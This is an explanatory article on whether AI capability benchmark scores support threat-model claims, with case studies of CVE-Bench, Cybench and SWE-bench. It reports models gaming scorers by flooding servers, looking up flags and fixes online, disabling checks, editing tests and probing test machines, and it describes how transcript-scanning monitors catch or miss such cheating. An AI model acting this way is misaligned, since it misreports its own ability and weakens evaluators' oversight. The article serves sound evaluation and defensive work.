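# Checking whether success on AI capability tasks reflects the ability a threat model requires

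## What a task score is supposed to show

A capability evaluation tests what an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do. Evaluators give the model a set of tasks, a program or a person marks each attempt, and the score is the share of attempts that pass. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of marking them. Older benchmarks mostly consist of questions with short answers. In many newer ones, called agentic benchmarks, the model uses a command line, a web browser or other tools and takes many steps before it submits a result. Companies, government institutes and independent groups use capability evaluations to measure ordinary skills, such as repairing software, and to look for dangerous capabilities, meaning abilities that could help someone attack computer networks, build a biological weapon or automate AI research.

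People act on these scores. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measurement to Meaning* that Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act refers to benchmarks as indicators for classifying models by systemic risk. Companies consult dangerous-capability tests before they release a model.

Evaluators have to make an inference to get from a task score to a decision. They start with a threat model, which describes how an actor could use an AI model to cause harm and which abilities each step requires. They then use the scores to make a capability claim, a statement about what the model can do, and ask whether it covers one of those abilities. This inference can be wrong because the answer leaked, the scoring was too lenient, or the task had an easier solution unrelated to the threat. It can also be wrong because a model failed the task despite having the ability.

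### Four links from a pass to a risk

In an invented example, the threat model concerns a programmer with no security training who uses an AI model to break into a water company's web systems from outside. One step requires finding an unreported flaw in unfamiliar software. To test whether the model can do this, evaluators write a small billing application, plant a flaw in the way it checks who may see which account, and store a secret string in an account the model isn't authorized to open. The model gets the application's code and a connection to a running copy. A scoring program records a pass if the model submits the secret.

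The result bears on the water company only if four things hold:

1. The scorer recorded a pass.
2. The model really did the task.
3. Doing the task needed the intended ability.
4. The threat model requires that ability.

Each of the four links can fail while the other three hold. The first fails, for example, if the model finds the flaw, opens the account and submits the correct secret with a full stop after it. The scorer compares the strings character by character, so it records a failure even though the model did everything the evaluators wanted to test.

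If the scorer instead accepts any string of the right length, a model can pass by making one up, without getting into the account. Opening the account still requires finding the flaw, and the threat model still depends on that ability, but the second link is missing because a pass no longer shows that the model opened the account.

The third link breaks if the model submits the genuine secret after reading it in a backup file that the evaluators forgot to delete. The scorer is right to accept the secret, but the run is evidence that the model can search through files.

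In the fourth case, the model finds the planted flaw by studying the code, as the evaluators hoped, but they reuse the result for a second threat model, in which the attacker is an employee of the water company. The employee already has an account with full access to the billing system, so they don't need to find a flaw to get in.

Evaluators can't verify the fourth link from the log of a run, so they have to deal with it before they write any tasks. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) recommends that they first identify the decision the test will inform, then the threat models and specific scenarios that matter for it. From these they derive the critical capabilities, which are those that form a bottleneck for the attacker, make up the hardest part of the work or allow a large increase in scale. Last, they set the level at which each capability becomes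 dangerous. In the paper's running example, the attackers are software developers employed at critical infrastructure. The list of critical capabilities excludes general programming skill, which these attackers already have, and researching the target from outside. It includes moving from one machine to another inside the network. The threshold is a model whose code does this and causes damage 10% of the time.

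They also describe a real case in which the fourth link fails. Several evaluators have borrowed tasks from CSAW, a capture-the-flag competition in which teams solve security challenges to find a hidden string called the flag. Some of these challenges test general computer science, such as finding a way through a maze, so solving them is little evidence that a model can carry out an attack.

Carter Musheno makes a similar argument in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, published in 2026 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Musheno holds that a skill becomes dangerous when it materially weakens a constraint on a credible path to harm. An evaluation should therefore name the actor, what the actor already has, the bottleneck that the model removes, and the human and physical obstacles that remain.

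Even links that are sound one by one may fail to join up. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, writes the problem like this:

$$Warr(C_1) \wedge Warr(C_2) \not\Rightarrow Warr(C_2 \circ C_1)$$

Here C₁ and C₂ are two inferences, Warr means that the evidence justifies an inference well enough for the use at hand, and C₂ ∘ C₁ is the combined inference. Evidence for each inference does not justify the combined one if the first does not establish what the second assumes. One study might show that a model finds planted flaws when it has the source code of the billing application. Another might show that untrained programmers who are given a list of flaws can break into a utility. Both findings may be right, but an outside attacker would usually lack the source code, so the first study does not show that the attacker could get the list of flaws that the second study assumes.

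### Construct, outcome and task validity

Psychologists faced this problem long before computer scientists did. They can't observe intelligence or a personality trait directly, so they have to argue that answers to a set of questions reflect it. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability (the construct) that its makers claim it measures. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the degree to which a score provides evidence for claims about the target phenomenon.

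The difference in wording reflects an old disagreement. Some theorists treat validity as a property of the test, which is valid if the ability in question causes the scores. Others treat it as a property of the conclusion that someone draws. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, think the two views are compatible but work with the second, which they put in a formula:

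$$M(F) \wedge A \rightarrow I$$

Measurements on a set of models support an inference only together with assumptions. Three statistical assumptions are enough to infer that the models would do about as well on further tasks of the same kind: the test data are independent of the models, the data are independent draws from one population, and there are enough of them. A claim about cyber ability in general needs much more. Freiesleben and Zezulka ask evaluators to state the inference, list its assumptions, collect evidence for and against each one, and narrow the claim to what the evidence supports.

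When a test score doesn't support a claim, narrowing the claim is often better than discarding the test. Salaudeen and colleagues give the example of a model that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. This is reasonable evidence that the model can answer textbook questions in linear algebra, but poor evidence that it reasons like a human expert. Evaluators need stronger evidence the further their claim goes beyond what they measured.

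In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) turned these ideas into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which rests on two conditions. Outcome validity, which covers links one and two, holds when a positive result from the scorer means that the agent did the task. Task validity, which covers link three, holds when an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the target capability. A third part of the checklist covers reporting, including whether developers state which capability they mean to test and why their tasks measure it. The checklist doesn't cover whether a threat model requires that capability.

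Zhu and colleagues collected 17 agentic benchmarks that leading developers used or that had won conference awards, and went through ten item by item. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten fell short in reporting. They then ran experiments to measure how large several of the flaws were.

| Benchmark | Subject | Flaw | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | Customer service | An agent that does nothing passes the tasks that the designers made impossible | 38% of tasks passed |
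| SWE-Lancer | Freelance programming | Agents could replace the tests that mark their work | Up to 100% with no task solved |
| KernelBench | Code for graphics processors | Random test inputs varied in value but never in shape or memory layout | Correctness overstated by about 31 points |
| WebArena | Using websites | Loose text matching, and a language model as judge whose accuracy nobody had checked | Overstated by 1.4 to 5.2% |
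| OSWorld, Chrome tasks | Operating a computer | Changes to live websites broke 13 of 46 tasks | One agent understated by 28 points |

The do-nothing agent scored higher on τ-bench's airline tasks than an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which solved 35% of them. The case also shows that task validity and outcome validity are hard to separate. Zhu and colleagues introduce it as a failure of task validity, because the agent needs no knowledge of ticketing rules, but later list it under the checks for outcome validity, because the scorer counts an unchanged database as success. The classification matters little as long as someone finds the flaw. The figures describe the benchmarks as they were in 2025, and their developers may have fixed them since.

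Other teams have adopted the checklist. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) presents a benchmark in which agents try to improve on published machine-learning results. After a pilot on raw research code exposed shortcuts, the team isolated the working agent from the held-out test data, gave the scoring to a separate agent and assigned another to inspect every run for gaming. The paper acknowledges that it still lacks a comparison with human researchers.

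Such care is often missing. Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, dated 2018 to 2024. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and a small language model, GPT-4o mini, narrowed them further to 522. Then 29 expert reviewers checked those by hand and kept 445, each of which introduced a benchmark for language models or substantially changed one. The reviewers coded every paper with the same questionnaire, which covered the phenomenon, the tasks, the scoring and the claims.

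Of the 445 papers, 78.2% defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions concerned contested notions such as harmlessness. Fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. About half (53.4%) offered evidence that the benchmark measures what it is meant to measure. Nearly every paper had at least one weakness.

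These counts describe what authors wrote about their tests, which is not quite the same as whether the tests work. The coding also required judgement. On a random sample of 46 papers that were reviewed twice, mean agreement was 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The counts come from conference papers, so they omit benchmarks that companies release without peer review. This matters for dangerous-capability tests, some of which evaluators never publish.

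### Passing or failing for the wrong reason

A shortcut is any way of passing a task that does not require the ability the task's designers wanted to measure, whether or not it breaks a rule. Cheating is a shortcut that breaks the task's rules or goes outside its permitted scope. Some evaluators use "cheating" more broadly, including the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman apply the word whenever a model exploits a gap between what a task should measure and how evaluators implemented it. NIST's companion page, *Background*, explains that the validity of a measurement depends on whether the evaluator's intent was violated, not on what the model intended. Neither usage implies that the model meant to deceive anyone.

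Solution contamination occurs when, during a run, a model can access information that reveals the solution and would not be available in the real setting. NIST reports that Scale AI, an outside evaluator, caught models looking up benchmark answers online. Performance fell by about 15% once Scale AI blocked Hugging Face, a website that hosts many benchmarks.

Training contamination happens earlier, when the task or its solution gets into the model's training data. Gekker and colleagues describe a model that had to extract a hidden string from a file. Without accessing the file, it wrote out a command along with the command's correct output, then submitted the right answer. The two kinds of contamination need different remedies. New tasks protect against training contamination, but CAISI notes that the other kind can occur even on tasks newer than the model.

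In grader gaming, the model satisfies the automatic scorer without doing the intended task. In another case from Gekker and colleagues, an AI system had to produce output identical to the contents of a file. It deleted the file and submitted an empty string, which earned a nearly perfect score. CAISI found a cybersecurity example in its own logs, where models crashed a server instead of exploiting the intended vulnerability.

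Shortcuts can break the third link even when they are permitted. On a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, a model that eliminates the wrong options and chooses what is left gets the same mark as a model that understands the subject.

Spurious failure is the opposite error, in which a model has the ability but fails because of a refusal, a broken tool, a faulty test or weak prompting. For example, some Chrome tasks in OSWorld stopped working when websites changed. This may well be the more serious error in a safety test, since a low score reassures people. A model might also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging, and a low score alone doesn't show whether the model is sandbagging or unable to do the task.

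Fixing one problem with a test can create another. Cutting off internet access removes an obvious source of solution contamination, but Gekker and colleagues observe that real attackers have the internet, so a test without it may no longer represent the scenario that worried the evaluators.

### The order in which models solve tasks

The direct way to find out why a model passed a task is to read the log of its run. The pattern of results across many tasks and models is a second source of evidence. Suppose a test measures one ability, and someone has ranked its tasks by difficulty without looking at the models' results. Weak models should then pass a few of the easiest tasks, and stronger models should pass those and some harder ones. The pattern need not be perfect. Item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimates task difficulty and model ability together, expresses the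 same expectation in probabilities.

Psychologists use the term "nomological network" for the set of relations a construct should have to tasks, processes and other measures. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) argues that complex abilities need such a network, because justifying how a score is used does not establish exactly what the test measures. An expected order of difficulty is one of the simpler relations to check, and it can turn out to be wrong.

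In their checklist, Zhu and colleagues recommend that developers inspect outliers in trial runs. If agents consistently fail easy tasks, those tasks may be impossible, and if they succeed only on difficult ones, there may be a shortcut. The same team found a fault in a cyber benchmark after noticing that agents passed one type of attack every time. The agents could meet the scorer's condition without carrying out the attack.

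An out-of-order success is a pass on a task that is, by an independent estimate, much harder than the others the model passes. A shortcut could explain it, but so could chance. If attempts are independent, a model with a 2% chance on each of 50 hard tasks will pass at least one about 64% of the time (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). Gekker and colleagues expect weaker models to succeed now and then for seemingly random reasons, and they recommend overlapping tasks so that no conclusion rests on a single pass.

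The difficulty estimate may also be wrong. Evaluators often base it on how long human teams took, but some code-breaking challenges take long only because a computer has to try a great many possibilities. Or the test may draw on more than one ability, and the model may be strong in one that people find hard, such as recalling obscure documentation. In that case the pass is genuine, but the assumption that the test measures a single ability is wrong.

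An orderly sequence of passes on easy tasks and failures on hard ones is weaker evidence of ability than it looks. If the easy tasks come from old competitions with published solutions and the hard ones from recent competitions, training contamination would produce much the same pattern as real ability. The sequence also doesn't help with the fourth link, because puzzles can get steadily harder even if no attacker needs to solve them.

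## Cyber tasks passed without the intended vulnerability

In late 2025 Hamin and Edelman described how CAISI had searched the logs of its own past evaluations for tasks that models passed in ways the designers did not intend. Two of the benchmarks it searched test offensive cyber ability. On CVE-Bench, models produced the result the scorer checked for without exploiting the intended vulnerability. On Cybench, they found the answers online.

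### Crashing the server on CVE-Bench

A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is an entry in a public catalogue of known software flaws. For *CVE-Bench*, Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2025) picked 40 critical web application flaws published in May and June 2024 and built a sandboxed copy of each vulnerable application. In the "one-day" setting the model receives the public description of the flaw, while in the "zero-day" setting it has to find the flaw itself. The team also reproduced a working exploit for every flaw to prove that each task was possible. Setting up one application and its exploit typically took a person 5 to 24 hours.

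Attackers can use the same flaw in many ways, so it is hard to write a program that recognises an exploit. CVE-Bench's scorer therefore checks for an attack's effects. It accepts eight: the site stops responding, or the attacker reads a secret file, creates a file, reads the database, changes the database, logs in as administrator, raises an ordinary user's privileges, or makes the server send a request to a forbidden address. To check for the first, the scorer requests the site's home page and records a success if the site doesn't respond.

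CAISI runs a non-public version that combines some of the public tasks with private ones. In each task, the model must use a specified flaw to cause a specified effect. In one task, OpenAI's GPT-4o was supposed to write a specially formatted request that would send the server into an infinite loop. Instead, it sent the server a continuous stream of random data until the server stopped responding. The scorer recorded a pass because it checked only whether the server had stopped responding.

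This is a generic denial-of-service attack, which makes a service unavailable. It doesn't depend on the flaw named in the task, so it would presumably have worked just as well if the server's owner had already fixed that flaw. The pass shows that GPT-4o can overwhelm one small, unprotected test server, which didn't require it to understand the description, locate the faulty code or work out an input that would trigger the fault.

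In its review of 15 CVE-Bench tasks, CAISI found that Anthropic's Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, o4-mini and o1 had, like GPT-4o, caused the required effect without exploiting the intended vulnerability. Several models found loopholes in the same few tasks, which suggests the fault lay mainly in those tasks rather than in one model's behavior.

Hamin and Edelman estimate that at least 4.8% of CVE-Bench logs contain a successful shortcut. The logs include failed attempts, so shortcuts must account for a larger share of passes. If half of all attempts passed, that share would be nearly one in ten. In its December 2025 evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI listed CVE-Bench scores of 66.7% for Opus 4 and 65.6% for GPT-5. A few passes gained through shortcuts could reverse that order. Evaluators can't correct these scores by subtracting 4.8 points, because the estimate pools several models and comes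 from older logs that CAISI had collected for other purposes.

### Looking up answers on Cybench

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) contains 40 tasks from professional capture-the-flag competitions. Competitors and organisers often publish walkthroughs after such events, and some of these include the flag. In the runs CAISI reviewed, models could reach the internet through the command line and Python. CAISI found three cases in which GPT-5 used an online solution to solve a task, and one in which o3 did. In one of these cases, GPT-5 downloaded a walkthrough, searched it for text in the flag's format and submitted the match. CAISI found no such successes among nine other models, including Opus 4 and DeepSeek's R1.

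These cases make up about 0.3% of the Cybench logs. GPT-5 succeeded this way more often than o3, an older model, but four successes are too few to establish a trend, and the number of runs varied by model. CAISI (2025) warns that the problem may grow if more capable models get better at finding new ways to cheat.

Answers also leaked from inside the test. CAISI discovered that agents had found a Cybench solution accidentally included in a task configuration file that they were technically able to open.

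CAISI uses the word "cheating" broadly, to include looking up flags on Cybench and passing CVE-Bench tasks without using the named flaw. Its old prompts didn't prohibit either.

Models tried to pass tasks without the intended vulnerability far more often than they succeeded. CAISI looked for flag guessing, in which a model makes up a flag from words and clues in the task description. All 14 models in this part of the review tried it on at least one Cybench task, and some did so in most of their attempts, but it never worked. On CVE-Bench, several models edited their own copy of the target's source code to remove its protections. CAISI presumes they were trying to change the remote server, which these edits couldn't affect. That may not be true in every case, since security researchers also edit local copies to understand how a program works.

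Failed attempts at shortcuts don't change the score, so they don't weaken the claim that a model can solve the tasks it passed. But evaluators can learn from them which weaknesses models will look for. For example, flag guessing would inflate scores if someone added a task with a short or predictable flag.

Later results on Cybench show much more cheating. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) ran 22 models on the benchmark's 23 medium-difficulty tasks, once each under three different prompts. When the prompt gave no instruction about cheating, 78 of 210 passes (37.1%) contained a sign of it, either a web search for the solution or an attempt to read the flag from the model's own test machine. An earlier audit that they cite found cheating in 16 of 464 successful Cybench runs. The UK AI Security Institute reports at least one attempt to cheat by every model it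 checked.

Differences in method explain part of the gap between 0.3% and 37.1%. CAISI's 0.3% is a share of all logs, whereas 37.1% is a share of passes. Kouremetis and colleagues gave their agents dedicated tools for searching and reading the web, while CAISI's agents had to improvise with the command line. Kouremetis and colleagues also counted a search as cheating if the query named the challenge or the competition, whether or not the model found a solution. A pass counts as cheated even if the model's search found nothing and it then solved the task by itself, so 37.1% is not the share of passes that depended on a leaked answer.

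Their other two prompts help to show how many did. A standard instruction told models to solve the challenge legitimately and not to search for the answer. A severe one listed forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure. The table leaves out Grok 4.20, which produced no valid run under the standard instruction, so each row covers 483 attempts by the same 21 models.

| Instruction | Passes | No sign of cheating | Some sign of cheating |
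|---|---|---|---|
| None | 205 | 130 | 75 |
| Standard | 204 | 174 | 30 |
| Severe | 181 | 173 | 8 |

Under the standard instruction, passes with signs of cheating fell by more than half, but the total number of passes hardly changed. Models apparently could solve many of these tasks without help and looked for the answer anyway. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 tasks with no instruction, 11 of them with signs of cheating, and 20 under the standard instruction, none with signs of cheating. Counting only the 8 clean passes from the first run would have badly underestimated its ability. A pass that used a shortcut doesn't show whether the model has the ability being tested.

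This result has several limitations. Kouremetis and colleagues estimate that chance alone can shift one model's score by about four tasks. The challenges date from 2022 to 2024, so a model that doesn't search for a walkthrough may still have memorized one from its training data. The severe instruction also led to 24 fewer passes than no instruction. Some of the lost passes may have depended on leaked answers, but the wording may also have led models to avoid legitimate work, because it bans reading flag files directly, which is the last step in many genuine attacks.

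Weaker models seem to depend more on the leaked answers. *CTFusion* (2026) reports that giving an agent web access raised its success rate on NYU CTF Bench, another collection of competition challenges, from 12.59% to 24.07%. The logs contained 71 cheating attempts, and in 63 of them the agent copied a flag. One software package available online exposed every flag in the benchmark. Telling an agent built on GPT-4.1, a model from early 2025, not to cheat lowered its score from 14.44% to 9.44%. Web access also has honest uses, so leaked flags may not account for the whole increase that came with it.

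### How CAISI searched its logs

CAISI had too many transcripts for people to read, so its staff built a scanner on Inspect, an open-source framework for running evaluations. *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (CAISI, 2025) describes the scanner, which sends a language model a three-part prompt for each transcript.

The first is a rubric, written separately for each benchmark, that lists the known kinds of cheating and an "other" category. Each category has examples of what to include and exclude. The reviewing model can add an "unintended solution" flag when the behaviour directly led to a pass. This flag separates the four successful lookups on Cybench from the many failed guesses.

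The second part is the transcript, with the instructions, the model's messages, its tool calls and the replies. The third is information about the task, including the original score and the intended solution. The reviewing model returns the categories that apply, its confidence in each from 1 to 10, a justification, and the numbers of the relevant messages. Three different models review each transcript, and CAISI reported only detections with an average confidence of at least 5. Staff then manually checked every reported case of successful cheating.

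CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes the trial and error that produced most of this design. The team deliberately started with reviewing models that flagged too much, such as any use of the internet or any successful solution that differed from the expected one. People then read the flagged transcripts and tightened the rubric. Disagreements between the models pointed to unclear rules. The models also struggled to tell whether a run had passed, so the team gave them the score. On capture-the-flag tasks they raised many false alarms, because competitions hide flags in many different places and a legitimate find can look like a lucky one. Giving the models the official write-up helped considerably.

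Human confirmation guards against false alarms but can't reveal what the scanner missed, so CAISI describes its percentages as lower bounds. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer et al., 2026), a guide by staff of CAISI, the UK AI Security Institute and other evaluators, recommends that people also read a sample of the transcripts in which a scanner found nothing. It suggests comparing several detection methods and revalidating the scanner whenever the reviewing model changes.

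Kouremetis and colleagues noticed that their reviewing model did well on short transcripts but missed cheating in those longer than 100 messages. The average transcript in their study had about 111. They added a program that searched for words and commands that suggested cheating, had the reviewing model look again at anything it had missed, and passed the unresolved cases to a person.

### Repairs to prompts, network access and scoring

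CAISI first revised its instructions, some of which were too loose and some too strict. The old CVE-Bench prompt forbade looking up further details of the vulnerability, and CAISI had not made clear that models could download the target's source code, as human researchers often do. The new prompt allows models to download the source code but still forbids looking up exploit code or detailed analyses of the vulnerability. It also states that causing the effect without exploiting the named vulnerability counts as a failure, and gives a generic denial-of-service attack as an example.

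A written rule doesn't affect the score unless someone enforces it. CAISI recommends discarding the offending runs by hand when violations are rare. When they are common, evaluators can add a language model to the scoring system to find violations and mark those runs as failures. The experiment by Kouremetis and colleagues suggests that enforcement will remain necessary. Under their severe instruction, web searches for solutions fell from 161 to 25, but probing of the test machine rose from 15 instances to 20, and seven models that hadn't probed it before began to do so.

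When setting internet access, CAISI had to weigh realism against the risk that agents would find solutions online. Its cyber agents mostly used the internet to install software, and sometimes to consult documentation or a public database of factored numbers that helps with code-breaking. The new policy lets cyber agents install packages and visit a list of approved sites, which blocks most walkthroughs but also blocks some legitimate research. Coding evaluations now run offline.

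The developers of CVE-Bench had meanwhile found loopholes in their benchmark. In *CVE-Bench v2.0*, Zhu, Kellermann and Kang report that they became suspicious when an agent built on GPT-4o kept passing a complex task that required it to make a web application contact a forbidden server. The agent had passed by contacting the server itself, because the scorer checked only whether the server had been contacted. The scorer now accepts requests only from the web application. This change affected three tasks and lowered success rates by up to 10%.

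In nine other tasks, the agent had to extract data with an attack that relies on delaying the database's replies. The old scorer passed any run in which a delay command appeared in the database's log, even if the agent had put it where the database would never execute it. Agents now have to produce the data. Zhu, Kellermann and Kang report that success rates fell by up to 32.5%. The nine tasks are only 22.5% of the 40-task benchmark, so this change alone couldn't have lowered the overall success rate by 32.5 percentage points. Perhaps the figure refers to a subset of tasks or includes other fixes. Zhu and colleagues, who used CVE-Bench as the test case for their checklist, report that the checklist reduced overestimation by 33% in absolute terms.

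Some of the smaller repairs fixed basic errors in the tasks. In two tasks the scorer had treated a failed login as a success, and in another anyone could open the administrator's page without a password. Version 2.0 also generates new secret strings at run time, so a model can't recite them from training data. None of the fixes the developers describe addresses overloading the server, so preventing that still depends on CAISI's new rule and its enforcement.

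An old version of a benchmark can stay in use after the benchmark is repaired. According to *CyberEvolver* (2026), version 2.1.0 tightened the success criteria further by requiring code execution on the server instead of a file upload. The same paper lists a score of 90.0% that OpenAI reported for GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 on version 1.0. The use of the older version doesn't prove that the model used a loophole, but it makes the score hard to compare with results on later versions.

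By July 2026, CAISI had moved on to other tests. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) lists CVE-Bench and Cybench as historical benchmarks and relies partly on ExploitBench, which uses 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. The model receives a vulnerable copy of the engine and the patch that repairs it, and must build the most powerful exploit it can. The score counts 16 achievements, from reproducing a crash to running code of the attacker's choice, so a model that only crashes the engine gets credit only for the crash. Anthropic's Mythos Preview earned 57.2% of the available achievements, and GLM-5.2 earned 21.4%. CAISI still uses the older benchmarks in its charts of capability over time, so any shortcut passes that remain in those results would affect the charts too.

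### Whether the attacker's easy route should count

In a comment on the announcement of CVE-Bench v2.0, a reader wondered whether the shortcuts are another form of intelligence that evaluators should consider. Someone who works in security could go further and argue that attackers only need a method that works. An attacker who can bring down a website by flooding it has no reason to study its code, so on this view CAISI discards evidence of a real ability when it marks such a run as a failure.

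For some threat models this is right. Suppose the worry is an extortionist who takes small online shops offline and demands payment. Either a subtle flaw or a flood of junk data would take the shop offline, so GPT-4o's run is relevant evidence, and CAISI's rule would hide it. The evidence is still weak, because a live website may have protection that a test server lacks, and flooding a server takes so little skill that a model may add nothing to what the extortionist could already do.

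The objection fails if the threat model is the theft of customer records, because making a server unresponsive doesn't give the attacker its database. It also fails if the threat model is an attacker who needs to find and exploit unreported flaws. A model could pass every denial-of-service task by brute force without being able to exploit any vulnerability, so evaluators who counted those passes would expect an ability they had never observed.

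Some online lookups would also help a real attacker. Criminals who attack unpatched servers can use published exploit code, so a model that finds such code and gets it working would be useful to them. CAISI's revised prompt forbids this. Scores under that prompt indicate whether a model can develop an exploit from a description, but they may understate what a novice could do with the same model and internet access. The Cybench lookups have no real-world equivalent, because a company's server doesn't come with a published walkthrough that gives its password.

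Some shortcuts don't help an attacker under any threat model. The agent that contacted the forbidden server directly did nothing to the web application it was supposed to attack. In the two tasks with the faulty login check, the scorer counted failure to get in as success.

Evaluators therefore have to write down the capability claim before they judge a run. GPT-4o's run passes if the claim is "this model can take a small website offline by any means" and fails if it is "this model can turn the description of a flaw into a working exploit". An evaluator who chooses the claim after reading the transcript can nearly always find a threat model that the pass fits. Putting the claim into the task's rules also makes comparisons between models fairer. As CAISI notes, loopholes penalise models that keep to the intent of their instructions, since those models do the harder task while others get the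 same marks for an easier one.

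## SWE-bench: faulty tests, leaked fixes and human review

SWE-bench tests whether a model can repair faults in real software. Developers use it to judge how much engineering work a model can do by itself, though it involves no attack and no hazardous material. OpenAI considers tracking that ability an important part of its Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities. The main flaw in the cyber benchmarks was that models could pass too easily. SWE-bench shares that flaw, but its tests also reject a good deal of correct work.

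### From a closed issue to a task

SWE-bench is built from material on GitHub, a website where programmers store and discuss code. Someone who uses a software library reports a fault in a post called an issue. A developer writes a fix, usually adds unit tests (short programs that each check one behavior), and submits both as a pull request. If the project's maintainers approve it, they merge it into the main code.

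SWE-bench, released in 2023, is built from reported issues and their fixes in 12 open-source Python projects. Each task starts from the project's code as it was before the fix. The model gets this code and the text of the issue, and has to write a patch, meaning a set of changes to the code. It isn't given the tests that will grade the patch. Some of these tests fail on the old code and pass once the historical fix is applied. The others pass both before and after the fix, and catch patches that break something else. The patch has to pass all of them.

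For SWE-bench Verified, a later version of SWE-bench, OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 problems in 2024 and kept 500. SWE-bench Pro, another later version, has 731 public tasks in several programming languages, with longer instructions. According to *TestJack* (2026), the makers of SWE-bench Pro gathered tasks in the same way but aimed for larger changes that span several files.

A pass shows only that the patch satisfied the tests one developer wrote to confirm one fix. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, point out that the grader runs only the test files the original developer changed, so a patch can break a function that those files don't cover and still pass. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, cite SWE-ABS, a project that wrote stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified. The new tests rejected about 20%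 of the previously passing patches from the top 30 leaderboard entries.

A failure is also ambiguous, because sometimes the test doesn't run. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page excludes 16 tasks that don't work reliably on Epoch's machines, for instance because a test needs network access. OpenAI scored GPT-5 on 477 tasks and Anthropic scored Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489, so two scores with the same label may not cover the same tasks.

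### Fixes within reach of the model

Every SWE-bench issue has a published solution, which appears in later releases of the library and in the project's history on GitHub. The copy of the project inside the test also contains it if the evaluators aren't careful. Solution contamination occurs when a model reads the fix in any of these places during a run.

CAISI searched for it with the transcript scanner it had also used on its cyber logs. The search covered 498 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which five models had each attempted once: OpenAI's GPT-5, o3 and o4-mini, Anthropic's Opus 4 and DeepSeek's R1-0528. The scanner also looked for test overfitting, in which a patch passes the tests but clearly wouldn't work as a fix.

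| Behaviour | Passes gained | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a newer version of the code | 2 | o3 |
| Reading the fix in the project's history | 0 | Opus 4 saw later changes, but not the fix itself |
| Fitting the patch to the tests | 5 | o4-mini |
| Editing the test files | 0 | All five tried |
| Making the tests load a newer copy of the code | 0 | o3 tried |

That is seven passes in 2,490 runs, or about 0.3%. In one of o4-mini's five passes, a check inside the program was failing because some keys and values overlapped. The issue suggested removing the duplicates, but o4-mini disabled the check instead. Editing the tests had no effect on the results because the grader restores the original test files before running them.

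On Pro, a newer model used leaked fixes far more often. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* that one frontier model copied the historical fix from GitHub word for word on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it still solved 237 of them. The other 114 make up 16% of the benchmark, which is enough to change leaderboard rankings. The result resembles the one on Cybench, where models looked up answers to many challenges they could have solved anyway.

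Dan and colleagues also cite SWE-Bench Pro Verified, a separate repair project in which blocking leaks turned 186 of one model's passes into failures. Only 15 failures became passes, so chance can't explain much of the loss.

While it works, the agent in the revised benchmark can reach only the server that runs the model, and the project's history no longer contains the fix. Grading takes place in a fresh copy of the project, because changes made outside the patch could affect the result when work was graded in the agent's own workspace. Some agents that couldn't download a component they needed made a fake one outside the patch, so their work passed in the workspace but failed in the clean copy. Dan and colleagues demonstrated a more extreme case with a scripted agent that repaired nothing, tampered with the software that runs the tests, and got full marks.

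### Tests that reject correct patches

In February 2026 OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark it had curated. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they flagged. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems.

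Most of these faults were of two kinds. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required an implementation detail that the issue did not specify. One issue asked pylint, a tool that checks Python code, to show variable types in its diagrams. The tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions, so a working patch that uses a different name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked functionality that the issue did not describe. For example, a single pull request to a mathematics library fixed three bugs, and the task described only one of them but tested all three.

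The 59.4% is a share of the problems OpenAI audited, and it comes to about 82 problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. OpenAI audited problems that a model kept failing. That is a sensible way to find tests that are too strict, but it would miss most tests that are too lenient, since models pass those.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation five months later, in July, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. This time an automated filter read the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. OpenAI then reviewed the flagged tasks in two ways. In the first, agents that could run the code investigated each task several times and a researcher made the final decision, which identified 200 broken tasks. In the second, five engineers reviewed each task, which identified 249. OpenAI estimated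 that about 30% of the benchmark is broken. Besides strict tests and missing requirements, the faults included misleading instructions and tests that covered too little of the requested feature. Engineers chose this last fault as the main one in 9.4% of all tasks.

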